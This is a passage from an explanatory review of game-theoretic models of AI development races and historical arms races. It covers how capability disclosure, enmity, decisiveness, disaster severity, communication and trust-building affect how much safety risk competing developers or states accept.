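Finally, the teams may not know even their own capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research when they wrote, since organizations knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth ηs, so the expected gain is εηs/μ. But the team also takes an extra risk of ε in the one case in n where it would have won anyway, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(ηn).

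The next table shows the chance of disaster for two teams, averaged over all the capabilities they might have.

| Enmity η | Importance of capability μ | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The race is always safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's. Whether it is more dangerous for them to know both or only their own depends on how strong the leader is likely to be. In the bottom row, a leader with a capability of 1.5 or more takes no risks if it knows only its own capability, but takes some if it sees a rival close behind. A weak leader takes risks when it knows only its own capability, and may take fewer if it learns that its rival is even weaker. With these numbers, disclosing the rival's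 capability reduces the average risk if the leader's capability is below about 1.18 and increases it otherwise. Strong leaders are more common when μ is higher, so disclosure does more harm at μ = 2 than at μ = 1.

Lower enmity reduces the risk whatever the teams know, unless the risk is already zero. Enmity can come from unequal rewards as well as from hostility. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by the winner to give away part of its profits. If the winner gave half to causes that every team valued as highly as its own profits, an enmity of 0.5 would in effect become 0.25. The leader in the narrow case could then double its safety to 0.4.

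More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because the second-best team is likely to be closer to the best. With an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 42% to 67% when capabilities are public, and from zero to 60% when no team knows any capability, even its own. If each team knows only its own capability, more teams can raise or lower the risk. With an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five raises it from 19% to 44% at μ = 2 but lowers it from 3% to about 1% at μ = 5. At μ = 5, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

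### When the better team can lose

In Armstrong and colleagues' model the smallest advantage decides the race, which makes cutting corners very rewarding for two teams that know they are close. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. Their competitors are two states, and state i wins with probability

exp(m·kᵢ) / (exp(m·kᵢ) + exp(m·kⱼ)),

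where k is a state's score and m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the winner is a coin toss. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning at m = 5 and 73% at m = 10. As m grows without limit, the model becomes Armstrong and colleagues'.

The effect is clearest when two equal rivals know they are equal. If one lowers its safety by ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4. Each rival balances this gain against the extra risk by choosing a safety of 2/(ηm), capped at 1. With an enmity η of 0.5, the rivals take no risks if m is 4 or less, but choose a safety of only 0.4 at m = 10. The next table applies the same reasoning to the two unequal pairs above when both capabilities are public.

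| Decisiveness | Chance of disaster, narrow gap (1.0 and 0.9) | Chance of disaster, wide gap (1.0 and 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| m = 5 | 19% | 4% |
| m = 10 | 58% | 4% |
| The highest score always wins | 80% | 0% |

Luck makes the narrow race much safer, because cutting corners no longer guarantees victory. But it makes the wide race slightly more dangerous, because the laggard takes some risks and occasionally wins.

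Emery-Xu and colleagues then compare the average risk when capabilities are public with the average risk when each state knows only its own. With an enmity of 0.9 and μ = 1.44, disclosure makes the race safer if decisiveness, m, is below about 6 and more dangerous if it is above that. When capabilities are not public, the risk always increases with decisiveness, unless the risk is zero. When they are public, the risk rises steeply at first but falls slightly once m passes about 20. With the same enmity and μ, disclosure does no harm at the extreme where the highest score always wins. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a 49% chance of disaster there with or without disclosure, and 20% if neither state knows any capabilities. With a larger μ, disclosure is harmful even at that extreme.

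Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that disclosure is useful early in a new field, when nobody knows which efforts will succeed, and dangerous near the end, when the remaining steps are clear. This would be hard to turn into policy, because states that compared their capabilities early on would still have a good idea of the gap between them later, when it would be safer not to know.

The danger also grows if the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster. When both states' safety counts equally and neither knows its own or its rival's capability, the risk in the example above rises from 20% to 56%. A state that takes more care alone gives up some chance of winning, but its rival now shares the benefit.

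### Four cases from the Cold War

Emery-Xu and colleagues match their predictions to four historical cases. In the 1950s the United States could not see how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union had. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed there could be hundreds by 1959. The United States built quickly, and by the time it learned the truth in 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Sputnik's launch, by contrast, showed that the Soviet Union was narrowly ahead in space. President Eisenhower, who had not been in a hurry, gave the American satellite program priority, and it put a satellite in orbit four months later.

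South Africa secretly assembled a nuclear weapon in 1979, and no rival raced to match it. The fourth case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states that know they are far behind don't try to catch up.

These cases are weak evidence. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose one for each combination of a small or large gap with public or private information, and the cases mostly describe how fast states built rather than how carefully. They have also explained the missile case in two different ways. In their August 2023 draft, they wrote that Soviet leaders went slowly because they knew they were ahead, but in the published article they wrote that the leaders were bluffing in the hope that the United States would give up.

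### A laggard with something to gain

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a race is most dangerous when the rivals are tied. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a tie can be safer than a gap. Its model has two states that always know each other's position, so it examines the effect of the gap, not of disclosure. Each state gradually learns more about a technology, and in each period it can deploy a version or wait. Deploying the most powerful version it knows how to build is risky, and deploying a weaker one is safer. A state that reaches the third and highest level of knowledge can deploy without risk.

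Suppose, consistent with the paper's assumptions, that a state has an 11% chance of causing a disaster if it deploys the most powerful version it can build, and a 1% chance if it holds back one step. Suppose also that the simplest version has a 14% chance of ending the race, whether by victory or disaster. A laggard that can build only this version has an 11% chance of disaster and a 3% chance of victory if it deploys it. If the laggard would otherwise be certain to lose, it should take this gamble when 0.14η is more than 0.11. This means an enmity (η) above about 0.79, at which losing is almost as bad as the disaster.

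If the laggard catches up, it can deploy something equally powerful with a 1% chance of disaster and a 13% chance of victory. Suppose enmity is 0.9 and the chance of reaching the next level of knowledge is 1% per period. The race then ends in disaster about 41% of the time if it starts with a gap and 7% if it starts with a tie. At an enmity of 0.5, the laggard waits, and the risk of disaster is about 7% in both cases. More generally, Stafford and colleagues find that a gap is more dangerous than a tie only if enmity is high and the laggard has a reasonable chance of succeeding with its existing technology.

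The two models give different results because being behind means something different in each. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a laggard that draws closer can win by being slightly more reckless than the leader. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a laggard that draws closer has also learned how to achieve the same capability more safely. Helping a laggard catch up is therefore most useful if it lacks knowledge and is already taking large safety risks. If it had given up, help could bring it back into the race. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study pacts in which the leader shares other discoveries and the laggard agrees to stay out of the race.

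### Secrecy and the rush to be first

Secrecy can also make rivals wait longer to claim the prize. In *Preemption Games with Private Information*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011) study two firms whose inventions improve by random jumps. Either firm can end the race at any time by patenting what it has, and whoever patents first has the advantage.

Suppose both firms would like to wait until their inventions were worth 10. If A can see that B has reached 9, A will patent at once to avoid being beaten. B can foresee this, so it will patent at 8, and the same reasoning leads both to patent even earlier. If progress is secret, A does not know when B is close, so it cannot reason this way. Each firm instead waits until its invention passes a threshold, which falls over time because the longer its rival has been working, the more likely the rival is to have something worth patenting. Hopenhayn and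 Squintani prove that, under certain conditions on the payoffs, the race lasts longer on average than it would if progress were public.

Two related models reach similar conclusions. *Potential competition in preemption games* (Bobtcheff and Mariotti, 2012) finds that firms tend to lose less of the prize by rushing when they don't know whether they have a competitor. *Negative results in science* (Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti, 2021) considers two firms that each learn privately about a risky project. A firm that is about to be the first to invest has to consider that the other may have held back because it saw bad results, so each firm gathers more evidence before investing.

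None of these three models includes a shared disaster. If the danger comes from releasing an immature system, a longer wait should make the race safer. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model the danger comes from development, so firms would increase the danger by developing for longer before claiming a prize.

### Why news of a halt is different

A developer chooses whether to halt, and a rival can respond to that choice. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, luck determines capability and teams cannot see each other's safety choices, so a team that learns its rival's capability can use that knowledge only to decide how much risk to take.

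In the narrow case, with capabilities of 1.0 and 0.9 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster was 80%, and the payoffs were 0.2 for the leader and 0.1 for the laggard. If the laggard first commits irreversibly to full safety, and the leader can see this, the leader can adopt full safety too and still win. There is then no disaster, and the payoffs rise to 1 for the leader and 0.5 for the laggard. The teams know no more about each other's capabilities than before, but the leader can now see what the laggard has chosen.

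The commitment would not work if it were secret. If the leader trusted the laggard and took every precaution, the laggard could overtake it with a safety just under 0.9. Slow news of a halt creates the same problem for Fudenberg and Koh's firms, which is why a higher detection rate helps. The deployment lag in their model of pacing also does harm by hiding a decision to speed up.

In practice the two kinds of information overlap. A single report of a rival's capability shows only where it stands, but a series of reports also shows how fast it is moving. Firms that can change speed need such a series to keep pace with each other, even though a single report might lead them to race. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave this possibility for future work, noting that information may play a different role when states can make agreements and respond to each other over time.

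It may be possible for an inspector to confirm a permanent halt without revealing how far the halted firm had got. Above the ceiling, a firm's response to a rival's halt doesn't depend on the rival's progress, so the inspector would only have to confirm the halt.

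## Does a worse disaster make rivals stop sooner?

In some models, developers hold back more as the possible disaster gets worse, but in others a worse disaster makes no difference or even prolongs the race. A disaster can be worse because it is more likely or because it does more damage, and the two don't always have the same effect. The models' results differ mostly because of their assumptions about what happens to the danger when one developer holds back.

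### When the danger ends with development

In the baseline model of *Racing to Ruin*, raising the hazard at every level lowers both the ceiling and the floor (Proposition 6). The next table shows the ceiling in the market-share example for different starting hazards. In each row the hazard grows at the same rate as before, and tied firms stop once it reaches 0.8.

| Hazard at the start | Ceiling | Chance of disaster by the ceiling |
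|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.20 | 83% |
| 0.2 | 3.47 | 78% |
| 0.4 | 1.73 | 63% |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 39% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0% |

The technology that starts out most dangerous is the least likely to end in disaster, because the danger makes the firms stop before they have crossed many levels.

More damage has a similar effect. If the disaster cost a firm twice the value of its future income, the firm would compare its proportional gain with twice the hazard. At the original starting hazard of 0.2, the ceiling would fall from 3.47 to 1.73, and the chance of disaster by then would fall from 78% to 39%.

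### When the danger remains after the halt

These results depend on both firms being safe once they have both stopped. In their online appendix, Fudenberg and Koh also consider a hazard that stays for ever at the level it had reached when the last firm stopped. If that level is above zero, disaster eventually happens, so a halt can only delay it.

A permanent hazard λ works like extra discounting, so an income of π a year is worth π/(r + λ). Another step forward raises π at the proportional rate g. It also raises the hazard at the rate λ′, which lowers the firm's value at a rate of λ′/(r + λ). The firm faces the existing hazard whether it continues or not, so that hazard is no longer a cost of continuing. The ceiling is therefore the first level at which, for tied firms,

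g ≤ λ′/(r + λ).

Adding a constant c to the hazard changes the right-hand side to λ′/(r + λ + c), which is smaller, so the firms reach the ceiling later. Multiplying the hazard by k changes the right-hand side to kλ′/(r + kλ), or λ′/(r/k + λ). If k is above one, this is larger, so the firms reach the ceiling earlier.

Suppose tied firms gain 0.8 from another step, the discount rate is 10%, and the hazard is 0.1e^t at level t. The ceilings are then:

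| Hazard | Ceiling if the danger ends with development | Ceiling if it remains |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.08 | 1.39 |
| Original plus 0.1 | 1.95 | 2.08 |
| Original doubled | 1.39 | 0.69 |

The added constant works like a higher discount rate. It makes future income less likely whatever the firms do, so they have less to lose by raising the danger further. Doubling the hazard also makes each further step do more harm. If the danger remains after a halt, news that existing systems are dangerous could therefore prolong a race, while news that the next ones will be much more dangerous could shorten it.

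In some cases the ceiling is infinite however high the hazard is. This happens when a permanent hazard is the same at every level, because λ′ is then zero. It also happens in the original market-share example, where the hazard grows at 40% per level. The right-hand side can never exceed 0.4, but tied firms gain 0.8 from another step, and multiplying the hazard doesn't change that. Firms might still stop when the ceiling is infinite, but the backward induction no longer guarantees that they will.

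A halt is more useful if safety researchers can reduce the remaining danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes the danger of moving to a more capable system from the danger of having a system at a given level of capability, which builds up every month. Safety knowledge reduces both. A slower laboratory reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge but spends more months there.

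If all the danger comes from having the systems, slowing down can make disaster more likely. Suppose the hazard starts at 5% a month and falls as safety knowledge grows at the rate Gan uses. The chance of disaster is then 37% if development takes 18 months and 43% if it takes 36 months. This assumes, as Gan does, that the danger ends when development is complete, for example because a highly capable system that is still under control helps make its successors safe.

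In Gan's main scenario, the two kinds of danger contribute equally at full speed, and slowing down helps a great deal. Three competing laboratories finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of disaster. If they followed a common rule that maximized their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 4% chance of disaster. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so they are not estimates of the actual danger.

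### A disaster that both sides suffer

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even an enormous disaster will not deter two states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence. Deployment costs the first state I. With probability q the system is safe and produces a value V, of which the second state gets a share S. Otherwise both states suffer damage D. The payoffs are

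leader: q(1 − S)V − (1 − q)D − I

follower: qSV − (1 − q)D.

Both lines contain the expected damage, (1 − q)D, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better if V is above

I / (q(1 − 2S)),

however large D is. But the leader expects to gain from deployment only if V is above

(I + (1 − q)D) / (q(1 − S)).

Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". In this range, a state deploys a system even though it expects to end up worse off, because it would be even worse off if its rival deployed first.

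Suppose deployment costs 10, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and the follower gets no share. The region runs from 12.5 to 37.5 if the damage is 100, and from 12.5 to 262.5 if the damage is 1,000. A worse disaster widens the region by raising its upper end, but doesn't change the value at which a state prefers to lead. If the follower gets a share, the region exists only if D exceeds SI/((1 − 2S)(1 − q)). Tan prints a different condition, but this one follows from the two thresholds.

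Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state considering a nuclear first strike compares striking with peace, because its rival will hold back as long as nobody attacks. The expected damage therefore lowers only the value of striking. With the same numbers, but with q as the chance of disarming the rival, victory would have to be worth more than 37.5 to justify a strike if the damage from failure is 100, and more than 262.5 if it is 1,000.

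The contrast depends on what each state expects its rival to do. Tan's follower always faces a rival that deploys, while the nuclear state that waits faces a rival that doesn't attack. In the next table, both of Tan's states can choose not to deploy, V is 25 and damage is 100. If both deploy, each is equally likely to be first.

| | B holds back | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −20, −10 |
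| A deploys | −10, −20 | −15, −15 |

This is an assurance game, so it has one equilibrium in which both developers hold back and another in which both deploy. A should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that B will hold back too. If the damage is 1,000, a chance of about 3% is enough. The damage drops out of A's comparison only when A is certain that B will deploy, so with a worse disaster, a smaller doubt is enough reason for A to hold back.

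Tan could reply that the race is already under way and V is growing. Once V passes 37.5, a state would deploy even if its rival held back. If both states know that V will reach that point, each can try to preempt the other by deploying earlier, as in Hopenhayn and Squintani's patent race, and deployment could come when V is only 12.5. But Tan's thresholds don't establish this, because they compare payoffs at a single moment and don't depend on how V changes.

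Tan's premise that waiting leaves the risk unchanged also conflicts with another part of the model, in which time spent on safety research makes the system more likely to be safe. If seven years of research give an 80% chance of safety, another three raise it to 90%. Suppose A can deploy now or let B deploy three years later. Waiting then lowers the chance of disaster from 20% to 10%, so the damage no longer cancels out when A compares the two options. A prefers to lead only if V is above 25 when the damage is 100, or above 137.5 when it is 1,000.

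Waiting can also raise the actual or perceived risk of disaster. If A thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and B's has only a 70% chance, then in A's view letting B go first adds ten percentage points to the chance of disaster. With damage of 100, this makes A prefer to lead at any value of V. Tan calls the extra incentive a "saviour premium". It grows with the damage, so if each state believes it is the more careful one, a worse disaster makes both hurry.

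A worse disaster makes a state more willing to wait if it thinks waiting would lower the chance of disaster, and less willing if it thinks waiting would raise that chance. The effect is proportional to the change in probability the state expects, so the severity of the disaster has no effect if the state expects no change.

Tan also predicts that a limited disaster would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. That follows if states learn from the disaster only that failure would be harmful. If they also concluded that the chance of a safe system was 40% rather than 80%, the value at which a state prefers to lead would double from 12.5 to 25.

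### How much risk rivals accept

During the Second World War, the physicist Arthur Compton heard that an atomic bomb might make the oceans or the atmosphere explode. According to his memoir, he first thought it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. He later said he would go ahead only if the chance of this was no more than about three in a million. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) uses this story to introduce a model of how much risk competitors accept.

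Each player chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Loosening the restrictions makes the technology more competitive, but loosening them past some unknown point causes a disaster for everyone. The chance of disaster depends on the least restricted technology. Any player with tighter restrictions than its rivals can therefore loosen them slightly without adding to the danger, so in every equilibrium in which nobody randomizes, all players choose the same level of restriction. The player that most values winning determines how safe that level can be.

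Suppose two players each think the disaster is ten times as bad as winning is good, and the chance of disaster rises in proportion to the level they choose. If a player with a 10% stronger technology would win 57% of the time, the chance of disaster in the safest equilibrium is 7%. If that player would win 95% of the time, the chance of disaster is 42%.

With these assumptions, the chance of disaster doesn't depend on how hazardous the technology is. If each level becomes twice as dangerous, the players choose a level half as high and face the same 42% chance. If the disaster itself is twice as bad, they are more careful, and the chance falls to 27%. But even with greater damage, Polborn's model also has an equilibrium in which everyone is as reckless as possible, because no player can reduce the danger alone.

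Polborn finds that two players are usually more dangerous than many. In the same example, the chance of disaster falls from 42% with two players to 21% with ten. By contrast, adding firms raised the ceiling in Fudenberg and Koh's market-share example, and Gan finds that adding laboratories makes each one race harder if their combined hazard at a given speed stays the same. The results differ partly because the models differ in what a disaster destroys. A firm with a tenth of the market has little income to lose and much to gain from its rivals. Polborn's players also risk their survival, which they value equally however many rivals they have.

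Polborn later worked with Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Wioletta Dziuda on a model in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources toward speed and makes a disaster more likely if AGI arrives. This reverses Polborn's earlier finding about the number of competitors. Firms above the critical market size race at an expected loss, much like the states in Tan's suicide region. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it also makes AGI more dangerous depends on whether the firms are above or below that size.

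### Where one-shot models put the switch

Several models have each side choose once between racing and restraint, to find how bad the disaster must be before joint restraint is stable. At RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) start from a prisoner's dilemma between two states. As Tan summarizes their result, joint restraint can become stable once the risk from misaligned AGI outweighs the advantage of being first. Tan objects that they model the choice before the race begins, when a rival's restraint is still possible.

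*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a simple formula for the switch. If neither side builds a superintelligent AI, both get zero. If one side builds it alone, there is a chance p of a disaster that costs each side D. Otherwise the winner gains W and the loser loses the same amount. If both build, each is equally likely to win. A side whose rival holds back should do the same if pD is greater than (1 − p)W, or equivalently if

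p > W/(W + D).

To deter a developer, the chance of disaster has to exceed 50% if the disaster would be as bad as winning would be good. The threshold falls to 10% if the disaster would be nine times as bad, and to 1% if it would be 99 times as bad. The essay uses this to answer the writer Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence could not work unless the chance of disaster was well above 50%. A commenter objected that winning might be at least as good as the disaster would be bad, for example to a leader who expected superintelligence to greatly extend human life.

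The switch doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose, since a side can't lose to a rival that holds back. But how bad it is to lose does matter when a side is unsure whether its rival will hold back. Suppose p is 20% and the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. A side should then hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to do the same. If losing were twice as bad, that threshold would be 55%.

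The essay and Tan reach opposite conclusions from nearly the same payoffs because they consider different cases. The essay's conclusion is about a side whose rival holds back, and the harm from a disaster then decides what that side should do. If the rival goes ahead, which is the case Tan considers, that harm cancels out of the comparison between stopping and continuing, in the essay's game as well as in Tan's.

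Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow one state to be ahead. Each state can race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause to make its technology as safe as possible. They measure the cost of a catastrophe, C, against the value of a safe victory, which they set at 1. Depending on C and the gap between the states, the game falls into one of four "worlds":

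- **Preemption:** both states race.
- **Trust:** the states play an assurance game.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses, but the laggard races in the hope of overtaking it.
- **Safe Harmony:** both pause.

We can roughly calculate when Preemption changes to Trust. Suppose the states are equal, the winner takes everything, and a state that races alone is sure to finish first. Racing alone is then worth 0.85 − 0.15C, while a joint pause gives each state an even chance of a safe victory, worth 0.5. The change happens when a catastrophe is about 2.3 times as bad as a safe victory is good, or about 1.3 times if the loser keeps 30% of the value of victory.

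In this example, C cancels if the rival is racing, so it can never lead to Safe Harmony. Safe Harmony is possible when a state that pauses may still win, because its win would prevent its rival's riskier victory. Roussel and colleagues find that uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence also makes pausing more attractive, since a sprint might fail.

They argue that a moratorium is becoming more likely because people see the danger as increasingly serious. Their evidence includes public opinion polls and open letters from researchers and company leaders. This is weaker evidence about governments, which are the players in their model.

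The table below compares the models. In the second column, it shows what each assumes about the danger when a developer holds back.

| Model | What holding back does to the danger | Effect of a worse disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Koh, danger ends with development | Ends it once the rival stops too | Lowers the ceiling |
| Fudenberg and Koh, danger remains | Stops it growing once the rival stops too | Multiplying a rising hazard lowers a finite ceiling; adding a constant raises it |
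| Gan | Allows more safety research but prolongs exposure | Favors slowing down if the added danger comes from advancing; may not if it comes from having the systems |
| Tan | Nothing, because the rival deploys at the same risk | None if only the damage grows; a higher chance of failure discourages deployment |
| Polborn | Nothing, unless every player holds back | More damage lowers the risk in the safest equilibrium; a more hazardous technology leads to tighter restrictions but, in the example, the same risk |
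| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Moving resources to safety lowers the risk but slows the firm | A negative expected value from AGI does not stop firms in large markets |
| Abraham, Kavner and Moon | Both states choose before the race begins | Joint restraint can be stable once the cost exceeds the first mover's advantage |
| *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* | Prevents disaster only if the rival holds back too | Joint restraint is stable once p exceeds W/(W + D) |
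| Roussel and colleagues | Lowers it if the cautious state may still win | Moves the states from racing toward pausing, at a cost that depends on the gap between them |

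## What do models of arms races say about fear and mistrust?

Arms race theorists have long studied how two sides that would both rather hold back can frighten each other into going ahead. Technology races share this problem, though in an arms race the danger usually comes from the rival's weapons rather than from an accident that ruins both sides.

### The burglar and the seagull

The economist Thomas Schelling compared nuclear powers that fear a surprise attack to a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each may shoot because he fears that the other is about to. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued in 1980), Schelling asked whether a small temptation to strike first could grow between two rational players as each allowed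 for the other's fear, then for the other's fear of that fear, and so on.

In his simplest model, fear does not grow. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a surprise attack 0.5 to the attacker and −0.5 to the victim, and a simultaneous attack 0 to both. Each side also has some probability of attacking when it shouldn't, through irrationality or by mistake, and both sides know these probabilities. If both are 20% and one side chooses peace, the other expects 0.64 from choosing peace and 0.4 from attacking. Both therefore choose peace, and since each can work out that the other will, neither has reason to fear more than the original 20% risk. If either probability is above 50%, both attack at once. Fudenberg and Koh's lowest threshold of trust has a similar all-or-nothing effect.

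Fear builds on itself when each side adjusts its response to the level of danger. Schelling's example is a warning system that may mistake a seagull for a bomber. A side that grows more afraid of attack will order its forces to respond to weaker evidence, which makes war from a false alarm more likely. Its rival is now in more danger and does the same. Both would be safer with less sensitive systems, but they would struggle to enforce an agreement because the sensitivity depends on orders that outsiders can't see.

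Schelling therefore looked for ways to remove the advantage of striking first. If each side's retaliatory weapons could survive an attack, neither would need to react quickly to a doubtful warning. He pointed out that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10% chance of surviving. The richer side might even gain by paying for improvements to its rival's warning system.

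### How a rare threat can make everyone arm

Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström found that fear can also spread without false alarms. In *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), two governments decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. The table shows one government's payoffs.

| | Rival refrains | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| Government refrains | 0 | −d |
| Government arms | μ − c | −c |

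Here d is the harm from facing a better-armed rival, μ is the benefit of being better armed than the rival, and c is the cost of arming, including political and moral costs. Each government knows its own cost but not its rival's. Because c is always below d, any government would arm if it were certain that its rival would. A government whose cost is below μ will arm no matter what its rival does.

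Suppose d is 10, μ is 0.1, and each government's cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 8. Only 1.25% of governments would arm regardless. But a government that expects its rival to arm with probability p will arm too if

c < (1 − p)μ + pd.

A 1.25% risk that the rival will arm is enough to make governments arm if their cost of arming is 0.22 or less, which raises the share that arms to 2.8%. A 2.8% risk frightens governments with costs of up to 0.38 into arming, and the share rises to 4.7%. It reaches 14% after five rounds of this reasoning and 50% after ten. After 14 rounds every government arms, although nearly all of them would have refrained if they had been sure that their rival would too.

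The governments don't have to live through these rounds. Each can work through them in its head, and arming is the only equilibrium. Baliga and Sjöström prove that this happens, however small μ is, when

F(c)d ≥ c for every possible cost c,

where F(c) is the share of governments with costs no higher than c. Consider a government with cost c that expects every government with a lower cost to arm. If it refrains, its expected loss is F(c)d. When that is at least as large as the cost of arming, the government arms as well, and the fear passes to the government with the next higher cost.

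Fear does not spread to every government if low costs are rare enough. Suppose the share of governments with costs below c is (c/8)² and μ is 0.9, so that about 1.3% would still arm regardless. The fear now stops spreading when 1.8% arm, because too few governments are nearly as aggressive as the first group. Everyone arming is still an equilibrium, but no longer the only one.

The doubt must also be mutual. In the original example, if one government's cost of arming became public, both could refrain whenever that cost was above 0.22, unless the other government was one of the few that always arm. Restraint would then be possible about 97% of the time, even though only one side's cost was known.

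Schelling found that fear doesn't compound when both sides know the basic odds. Baliga and Sjöström's governments also know the odds, but fear compounds among them because some are more easily frightened than others, so each increase in risk leads more of them to arm. Fudenberg and Koh's rational firms all have the same payoffs, and all remain willing to stop despite a small chance of meeting a firm that never stops. Fudenberg and Koh's results may therefore understate the harm a few such firms would do among firms with varied private motives.

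### What talk can do

Suppose the two governments can each announce "Hawk" or "Dove" before deciding whether to arm. The announcements carry no penalty and bind nobody, and every government wants its rival to disarm. Baliga and Sjöström show that if the more aggressive governments said Hawk and the rest said Dove, both sides would still arm. Talk can help when the most aggressive and the most peaceful governments say Dove, and only those in between say Hawk.

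Governments between the peaceful and the very aggressive care most about matching what their rival does. They say Hawk because they can then predict exactly what the rival will do, since two Hawks both refrain from arming, while a Hawk and a Dove both arm. Peaceful governments say Dove because saying Hawk would draw them into more arms races. Very aggressive ones say Dove so they can arm against a rival that trusts them.

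In the example with μ = 0.1, governments with costs between about 1.20 and 1.72 say Hawk. After two governments have said Dove, each faces a 16% risk that the other will arm. That risk would frighten any government with a cost below 1.68, but those between 1.20 and 1.72 have already said Hawk, so the fear does not spread to any more governments.

The next table gives the outcomes for three values of μ. In the remaining cases both governments arm, as both always would without talk.

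| Benefit of being better armed (μ) | Would arm regardless | Neither arms | One arms alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.25% | 62% | 23% |
| 0.01 | 0.125% | 85% | 11% |
| 0.001 | 0.0125% | 95% | 4% |

Talk works almost perfectly only when truly aggressive governments are extremely rare. In the top row, 15% of governments say "Dove" and then arm. Most of them are not truly aggressive and would have refrained from arming if they had trusted the other side. Governments can also ignore what the other side says, so there is always an equilibrium in which both do so and arm.

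Baliga and Sjöström illustrate the three kinds of government with historical cases. Britain sincerely sought a naval agreement with Germany in 1912, and Winston Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for 1913, but Germany refused. In 1935 Hitler accepted a limit of 35% of the British fleet and later broke the agreement. Ronald Reagan began as a Hawk and later concluded arms-control agreements with the Soviet Union. These cases can't show how often talk prevents an arms race.

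### A step that only the trustworthy will take

If words are too easy to fake, a government can show that it is trustworthy by taking a risk. According to Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), this works only if trustworthy states are willing to take bigger risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones.

Offensive realists, who think states must assume the worst of each other, doubt that any such step exists. They argue that a hostile state will also take a step that carries little risk, to lull its rival, while a peaceful state will be afraid to take one that carries a lot. Kydd replies that both kinds of state lose equally when a rival exploits them, but a hostile state that takes the step also gives up a chance to exploit its rival. Some steps should therefore be acceptable to a peaceful state but not to a hostile one.

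*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) describes Kydd's model using payoffs in which a trustworthy state gets 2 if both states cooperate and 1 if it exploits a cooperative rival. For an untrustworthy state, these two payoffs are reversed. Either kind gets −1 if its rival exploits it and 0 if neither cooperates. If the states meet only once, a trustworthy state should cooperate only if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to be trustworthy.

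Suppose the probability is only 20%, but the states first play a round with half the usual stakes. If trustworthy states cooperate in that round and untrustworthy ones don't, each state learns what its rival is. Two trustworthy states then cooperate in the full-sized round, and all other pairs do not. The total payoffs over both rounds are:

| | Cooperates in the small round | Does not |
|---|---|---|
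| Trustworthy state | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Untrustworthy state | 0.1 | 0.2 |

For a trustworthy state, the small round has an expected payoff of −0.2, but it opens the way to a large round with an expected payoff of 0.4. If the state refused, it would get only 0.1, from exploiting a trustworthy rival. An untrustworthy state could also get 0.4 in the large round by deceiving its rival, but it would lose 0.3 in the small round by pretending to be trustworthy, so it does better to take 0.2 at once.

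The first step must be neither too small nor too large. If the first round had a fifth of the usual stakes, some untrustworthy states would also cooperate, so cooperation would no longer prove that a state was trustworthy. At full stakes, trustworthy states would refuse to cooperate. If the probability that a rival is trustworthy, t, is below one half, the stakes of the first round must be between 2t and 2t/(1 − 2t) times those of the second. That range is 40% to 67% for t = 0.2, but only 10% to 11.1% for t = 0.05. Kydd is right that a suitable step always exists, but very distrustful states would have to judge its size, and each other's motives, very precisely.

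Kydd applied the theory to Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. Kydd's model assumes that each state sees exactly what the other did, which is often untrue. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, find that misperceptions eventually give way to cooperation if both sides know about them, but can trap the two sides in conflict if they are private. When memories are limited, conflict may be cyclical.

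### When a rival may be arming in secret

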